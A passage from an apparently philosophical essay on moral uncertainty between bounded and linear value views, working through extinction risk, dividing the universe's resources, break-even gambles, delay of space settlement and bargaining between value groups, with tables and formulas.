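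The reply matters even if it only partly persuades her. Suppose she starts with 1% credence in linear goods and 50% in linear bads, then shifts to the linear view half of the 49% she had given to views with a ceiling but no floor. Her credence in linear goods, p, rises to 25.5%, so one unit of bads offsets about two units of goods, and a universe-wide future is better than extinction unless more than a third of its resources go to bads. A defender of the asymmetry can answer that the two cases don't feel equally bad, and that this difference is the intuition she started with.

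Counting happiness and suffering equally also doesn't mean that equal resources can produce equal amounts of each. If the worst use of a star system were ten times as bad as the best use is good, devoting about 9% of resources to the worst use would cancel the good from devoting the rest to the best use, even for someone certain of total utilitarianism.

Others accept the asymmetry but think good futures are far more likely than bad ones. People often create happiness on purpose and seldom want suffering for its own sake, so greater wealth and better technology should let them remove much of it. If the future has a one in a thousand chance of being bad on balance, and bad futures are as intense as good ones, the jointly aggregating mixture favours survival when p is above about 0.05%.

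This optimism helps less with separate aggregation, where a small share of bads can cancel the value of a future that is very good on balance. Suffering can occur on a large scale without anyone wanting it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that farming inflicts lives of misery on tens of billions of animals every year, and they think this may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being over recent centuries. If they are right, bads make up far more than 2% of the present world, although hardly anyone who buys meat wants animals to suffer. An optimist can answer that a richer civilisation will find other ways to produce food. At a weight of fifty, she also has to expect it to avoid nearly every other large-scale harm of this kind, including those its members don't recognise as harms.

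## Which decisions the linear term governs

The linear term can be enormous and still make no difference to a choice. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity will eventually fill the reachable universe, whether or not a city builds a new hospital. With 1% credence in the linear view, agreement between the two views at small scales, and 10^22 star systems within reach, the linear term is worth about 10^19 either way. The value of that distant future cancels when the two options are compared, so the choice depends only on the hospital's own effects.

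### A test by differences

To compare options A and B, we subtract one option's value on the mixture from the other's:

The mixed view's value for option A minus its value for option B is (1 − p) × (bounded value of A − bounded value of B) + pλ × (linear value of A − linear value of B), where p is the weight on the linear view and λ converts linear value into the bounded view's units. The linear term determines which option ranks higher whenever its absolute value is larger than the bounded term's.

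Each value is an expected value, and A is better if the sum is positive. When both differences have the same sign, the views favor the same option, so the credences don't matter. When the signs differ, the better option is the one favored by the larger weighted difference. Greaves and Ord illustrate the general principle with a bicycle. The chance that someone steals an unlocked bike on a given day is probably below 5%, but people lock their bikes because losing one is far worse than having to turn a key.

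The examples below apply the test to four choices. Unless stated otherwise, p is 1%, λ is 1 and the saturation scale is one star system.

| Choice | Change in the bounded term | Change in the linear term |
|---|---|---|
| A sure society of half a star system, instead of an even chance of 1.2 systems or nothing | +0.044 | −0.001 |
| Using one more distant system well, when 100 are already secure | +2 × 10^−44 | +0.01 |
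| Cutting extinction risk by one in a million, if survivors would fill the universe | +10^−6 | +10^14 |
| A 0.001% chance of the best future, instead of a sure utopia of one star system | −0.63 | +10^15 |

In the first row, the bounded view favours the sure society, the linear view favours the gamble, and the bounded view outweighs the linear one by a factor of 44. The bounded view also outweighs the linear one in many other choices that affect only one planet, but only if little exists elsewhere. If the planet belongs to a civilisation with twenty secure star systems, the bounded term is almost flat, so the linear term again determines the choice.

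The choice must also have no effect on the distant future. If building the hospital raised the chance of the best future by more than one in 10^20, that alone would outweigh everything that could ever be at stake on the bounded view. Nobody can estimate a probability that precisely. The possible effects on the distant future cancel only if the hospital is almost exactly as likely to harm it as to help it. If a person suspects even a slight imbalance, the linear term governs her decision about the hospital too.

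The second row shows that once a hundred systems are secure, the rest of the universe can add about 4 × 10^−44 to the bounded term and 10^20 to the linear term. The linear view alone then determines how people should use a distant galaxy, provided that the project doesn't endanger the systems they already have.

### Agreement about survival, disagreement about its price

On both views, preventing extinction is worthwhile if the future is good in expectation. That condition is harder to meet if suffering counts without limit and goods don't. The views differ on how much to sacrifice to prevent extinction. Suppose a society that will only ever use one star system can lower its extinction risk by one in a million. On the bounded view, it should give up at most about two millionths of its resources. Now suppose there is also a one-in-a-billion chance that the survivors will fill the universe.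 On the mixture, the reduction in risk is worth about 100,000 and everything the society has at home is worth 0.64, so it should accept any sacrifice that doesn't itself threaten survival.

The views also differ on whether to work on survival or on the quality of the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a near-term catastrophe such as extinction, and that futures without one achieve on average 10% of the best feasible value. Removing the risk would then add 2 percentage points of that value, while making all of those futures ideal would add 72, or 36 times as much.

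A linear view might give a figure like that 10%. If surviving futures are at 95% on a bounded view, removing the risk adds 19 points and perfecting those futures adds 4. With λ = 1, the mixture follows the linear view's figures. When the ranges are equal, λ is 10^−22, and the mixture gives about 19 points for removing the risk and 5 for perfecting surviving futures. MacAskill thinks progress on improving good futures is probably harder to make, so he doesn't conclude that it deserves 36 times the effort. He puts the two kinds of work "in the same ballpark".

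### Dividing the universe

The two views may want different things from the same resources. Suppose the bounded view values ordinary flourishing lives, the linear view values some exotic form of bliss, and neither gives any value to what the other wants. If x star systems go to the bounded view's use and the rest to the linear view's, the mixture is

(1 − p)(1 − e^(−x)) + pλ(N − x).

Moving one more system to ordinary lives helps as long as (1 − p)e^(−x) is greater than pλ. The best division therefore gives the bounded view

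x = ln((1 − p)/(pλ))

systems, which is the marginal crossover from before. At p = 1%, that is about 4.6 systems. The bounded view gets 99% of everything it wants, and the linear view gets all but 5 parts in 10^22.

Someone choosing how to use the universe can satisfy both views almost completely, but the bounded view does well only when that person gives the linear view little credence.

| Credence in the linear view (λ = 1) | Systems for the bounded view | Share of its ceiling that it reaches |
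|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 99% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 89% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 50% or more | 0 | 0 |

At even credence, the sum is highest when every system goes to the linear view. Even the first sliver of a system is worth no more on the bounded view than on the linear view, and a whole system is worth only 0.63 on the bounded view but 1 on the linear view. Five systems would practically satisfy the bounded view and are a negligible fraction of the universe, but moving them from the linear view to the bounded view would still lower the sum, because on the linear view a system is worth the same however many others there are.

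The same reasoning rules out leaving the whole Milky Way to ordinary lives, which a person who doesn't know the saturation scale might want to do to be safe. This would take only about one 50-billionth of the linear view's resources. But if the saturation scale is one star system, the extra systems are worth about 0.01 through the bounded term and two billion through the linear term. She can justify leaving the whole galaxy to ordinary lives on the mixture if she gives enough credence to larger saturation scales or chooses a smaller λ. With equal ranges and p = 1%, the bounded view gets about 55 systems.

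Economists use quasilinear functions, which add a part that levels off to a linear part, to describe how people spend money. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) applies one to a person with selfish and altruistic aims. As she gets richer, she satisfies her selfish aims and then spends every further dollar on others. Forethought notes that the very rich haven't behaved much like this so far. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion. Either the selfish part levels off much later than one might expect, or some selfish aims never level off.

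### When nobody can divide the prize

The division works because a few systems can adopt one way of life and the rest another. But a civilisation might have to adopt a single way of life everywhere, perhaps because the first settlers' values will spread to every later settlement. On the mixture, ordinary lives everywhere are worth 0.99 and bliss everywhere is worth 10^20. The civilisation would therefore choose bliss for every system, even though ordinary lives are better on the bounded view, which has 99% of the credence. If the two views are given equal ranges, the totals are 0.99 and 0.01, so it would choose ordinary lives for every system and none would have the bliss that is better on the linear view.

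A bounded view may also place value on what happens outside the territory allotted to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention environmentalist views on which the only good outcome is to keep most of the accessible cosmos as a permanent nature preserve. A small plot isn't enough for that. If such a view is bounded, the linear term outweighs it at λ = 1, because losing the preserve subtracts at most 0.99 and the galaxies add 10^20.

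Risk prevents a compromise for a different reason. Ten star systems can go to one use and a billion to another, but a civilisation can't be extinct in some systems and safe in others if the danger threatens all of them at once. It could toss a coin to decide whether to take the risk, but that doesn't help. If it takes the gamble with probability t, its expected value is

(1 − t) × value of the sure option + t × value of the gamble,

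which changes at a constant rate as t rises. The best t is therefore 0 or 1, except when the two options are exactly equal. Dividing resources pays because the bounded view's first few systems are worth far more to it than later ones. The first percentage point of risk has no such advantage over the next.

### The break-even gamble

Consider a choice between a sure common-sense utopia and a gamble that leads to something larger if it succeeds and extinction if it fails. We can calculate the chance of success that makes the two options equally good. To keep the numbers simple, we assume that the utopia uses one star system and that the bounded view reaches its ceiling at exactly one system. On the mixture with λ = 1, the utopia is then worth 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, and a prize of R systems is worth 0.99 + 0.01R.

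| Prize | Chance needed, bounded view alone | Mixture, equal ranges | Mixture, λ = 1 | Linear view alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 star systems | 100% | almost 100% | 50% | 1% |
| 1,000 star systems | 100% | almost 100% | 9% | 0.1% |
| The Milky Way | 100% | almost 100% | 5 × 10^−10 | 5 × 10^−12 |
| All 10^22 systems | 100% | 99% | 10^−20 | 10^−22 |

The last row is the direct conflict between the views. With λ = 1, someone who is 99% sure that value has a ceiling should swap a guaranteed utopia for anything better than a 10^−20 chance of the best future, which is about the chance of tossing 66 heads in a row. With equal ranges, she should want a chance of at least 99%. (On the exponential curve, one star system reaches only 63% of the ceiling, and the two figures become 6 × 10^−21 and 63%.)

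These break-even chances are also the utopia's share of the prize's value, because the von Neumann-Morgenstern method measures value by gambles of this kind.

Her attitude to such gambles limits the values of λ she can accept. If she refuses the 0.001% gamble and has 1% credence in the linear view, λ must be below about 10^−15. But common-sense utopia is mostly great only if λ is below about 10^−20. If λ is between these two values, she would refuse the gambles most people would refuse, but would still have to regard common-sense utopia as achieving only a small fraction of the possible value.

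The bounded and linear views conflict over expansion mainly when it puts at risk the small good future the home society already has. If a failed expedition would leave that society unharmed, the bounded term hardly changes, and the attempt can be acceptable on both views.

### The safety-focused and upside-focused options

The two policies from Moorhouse and MacAskill that came up under the median rule offer odds closer to those of an ordinary policy choice.

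| Option | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0 |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0 | 20% | 10% |

Whether safety or the upside-focused option is better across Moorhouse and MacAskill's three views (one unbounded, one with a ceiling and a floor, and one with only a ceiling) depends on the scale used to compare the views. If the gap from extinction to the best future is set equal across the views, safety is far better, and the upside-focused option is far worse than extinction. If the variance is set equal, safety is only slightly better. Under the pairwise method, the upside-focused option is far better.

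Applying the test to each view separately shows why. The next table uses their illustrative values for each outcome, treating the near-best future as the best and the dystopia as the worst. Equal variance requires a prior over outcomes, so we assume 33% for each of the best future, utopia and extinction, and 1% for the worst future. A positive number favours the upside-focused option.

| Method | Unbounded view | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only | Sum |
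|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gap from extinction to best | +0.55 | −0.17 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Equal variance | +1.13 | −0.37 | −1.01 | −0.25 |
| Pairwise | +5,499 | −0.17 | −1,000 | +4,499 |

The view with both a ceiling and a floor changes the verdict only under equal variance, where the other two views almost cancel out and it makes the safer option come out ahead. The main disagreement is between the unbounded view, which favours the upside-focused option for its 70% chance of a near-best future, and the ceiling-only view, which treats that option's 10% chance of dystopia as a catastrophe. If the upside-focused option carried an extra 10% chance of extinction instead of a 10% chance of dystopia, it would be better under all three methods. The example therefore illustrates the effect of unlimited suffering more than the effect of a ceiling on goods.

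The result under equal variance is also sensitive to the prior. If the prior gives each of the four outcomes a 25% chance, the upside-focused option wins, because a dystopia this likely raises the variance of the ceiling-only view's values and so reduces that view's weight.

To consider ceilings alone, we can leave out the ceiling-only view and give 99% credence to the bounded view, which has both a ceiling and a floor, and 1% to the linear view, which has neither. As a fraction of each view's gap between extinction and the best future, safety is better by 0.17 on the bounded view and upside is better by 0.55 on the linear view. Upside is better overall if that gap is more than about 31 times as large on the linear view as on the bounded view. With λ = 1, it is 10^22 times as large.

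### Delay against reach

A civilisation that waits before settling space can reach fewer galaxies, because the expansion of space carries some out of range. Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical waste* that delay means an extremely large number of potential lives are never lived. Yet he concludes that standard utilitarians should try to make technological development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible, because the probability that settlement eventually happens matters most.

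The reachable region has a radius of about 16.6 billion light years, and each year of delay shortens this by about one light year. The volume within reach falls by three times that proportion, or one part in 5.5 billion. This is a loss of about 1.8 trillion star systems a year, nine times as many as in the Milky Way. On the linear view, however, the loss is only as bad as a one-in-5.5-billion increase in the risk of extinction. If waiting lowered that risk by one percentage point, a delay of up to about 55 million years would be worthwhile, counting only the loss of reach.

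Waiting also risks extinction. Greaves and Ord put the historical frequency of mass extinctions at one per 100 million years. If each would destroy a civilisation confined to the Earth, a year's wait carries a risk of one in 100 million, an expected loss 55 times as large as that from the lost galaxies.

On the bounded view, losing distant galaxies makes almost no difference, but the risk of extinction matters a great deal. Safety therefore comes first on both views, and also on the mixture for any p and λ. Bostrom thinks some mixed ethical views, which combine utilitarian considerations with other criteria, lead to a similar conclusion. He doesn't mean a weighted sum over theories, but the conclusion holds for that as well. He says utilitarians with person-affecting views should accept a modified version. They have an extra reason to hurry, because people alive today can't benefit from technology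 that arrives after they die. A view that discounts later welfare gives a similar reason to hurry.

Delay can also help people make better use of the resources they reach. On the linear view, a thousand years of preparation loses less than two ten-millionths of the reachable resources. If it raised the value of each resource by one part in a million, the gain would be more than five times the loss, setting aside any danger during the wait.

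All this treats humanity as a single decision-maker. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that the world might let whoever arrives first claim resources beyond the solar system. Humanity as a whole would still lose little by waiting a thousand years, but any group that waited that long under this rule could lose its entire share to less patient groups, unless an agreement bound them to wait too.

### Trade between people with different values

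Different people may also hold the two views, some bounded and some linear, and they can bargain. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes an arrangement in which people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and total utilitarians get every other reachable galaxy. Each group gets a future very close to the best possible by its own standards. Forethought thinks trade might lead to this arrangement even if one group started as a much smaller minority than the other.

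A deal between groups that hold the different views can resemble the best division of resources within one person's mixture. But it doesn't require an exchange rate between the views, because each group judges the deal on its own scale. The deals they can reach depend on what each group owns at the start and what happens if talks fail.

John Nash proposed that two bargainers should choose the division that maximises the product of their gains from agreeing. Under this rule, if both groups would get nothing without an agreement, the group with bounded values gets about 51 of the 10^22 star systems. The mixture gives the bounded view the same number at 50% credence with equal ranges, but none at the same credence with λ = 1. Someone with bounded values may therefore get more by negotiating than her values would get from half of another person's credence.

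The deal is harder to reach if the group with bounded values already owns half the universe, because it then has almost nothing to gain from a sale. If extra resources always add slightly to the value it gets, without ever bringing it to the ceiling, it loses a little with each system it gives up. The linear group has to offer something the other group still wants. Forethought lists several possible grounds for a trade, including differences in attitudes to risk, in how soon people want resources, and in the places they care about.

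Different attitudes to risk can make a deal possible between the two groups. Suppose the group with bounded values has a claim to a million distant systems, with a 50% chance that aliens already occupy them all, while the linear group owns ten nearby systems for certain. If they swap, the bounded group's expected share of its ceiling rises from 50% to 99.995%, and the linear group's expected holdings rise from 10 systems to 500,000. Both gain because the linear group takes the risk while the bounded group stays safe. The same difference in attitudes makes the two views conflict when the gamble is for the whole of civilisation.

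Groups with linear values have less to offer one another. Each wants as many systems as it can get for its own purpose, so when one group gains a system, another usually loses it. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob would probably gain more from trading with Claudia than with each other, even though the two of them have more similar-looking values. Two linear groups can still gain from trade if some hybrid use of resources is nearly ideal for both, but Forethought thinks that is unlikely when each group's ideal is very specific.

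People other than total utilitarians might therefore buy distant galaxies too. Some might want billions of blissful copies of themselves, or more galaxies than their rivals. Forethought guesses that if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about one in a hundred people with roughly linear preferences. If these altruists control resources in that proportion and all agree about what is best, they might hold about 1% of the universe after buying out everyone with bounded values. That is far too little for a mostly-great future on the linear view.

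An early agreement could leave more for total utilitarians than a late one. Most people today would gain a lot from goods whose value levels off, such as health and security, and a bargain could provide these with few resources. Once people have such goods in abundance, Forethought suggests, whatever they still want may be linear and much harder to satisfy. But with an early agreement, people might also settle the future before they had thought much about what they value.

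Majority voting can remove the advantage of dividing resources. Forethought notes that a majority could ban activities that it doesn't much value but a minority values enormously. If common-sense voters banned exotic minds throughout the universe, they would gain little, since one galaxy was enough for them, while the linear group would lose almost everything.

Threats are a more serious danger. On a bounded view that counts goods and bads separately, one star system of misery can cancel the value of a utopia. A linear group could threaten to create that misery with one part in 10^22 of its resources. A small amount of resources is enough to satisfy people with bounded values, and for the same reason it can be enough to extort them. Forethought points out that even a small risk that someone carries out a threat can remove much of the expected value of a bargain, and it doubts that every group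 would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

Forethought thinks that if people could prevent such threats, trade would probably lead to a mostly-great future on bounded views but not on linear ones. It recommends giving a small share of all resources to views that are easy to satisfy. A footnote in MacAskill's edition adds that how much this matters depends on the scale used to compare bounded and unbounded views. At p = 1%, a galaxy set aside for common-sense utopia adds at most 0.99 to the mixture if λ = 1, but it supplies 99% of the achievable value if the two views have equal ranges.
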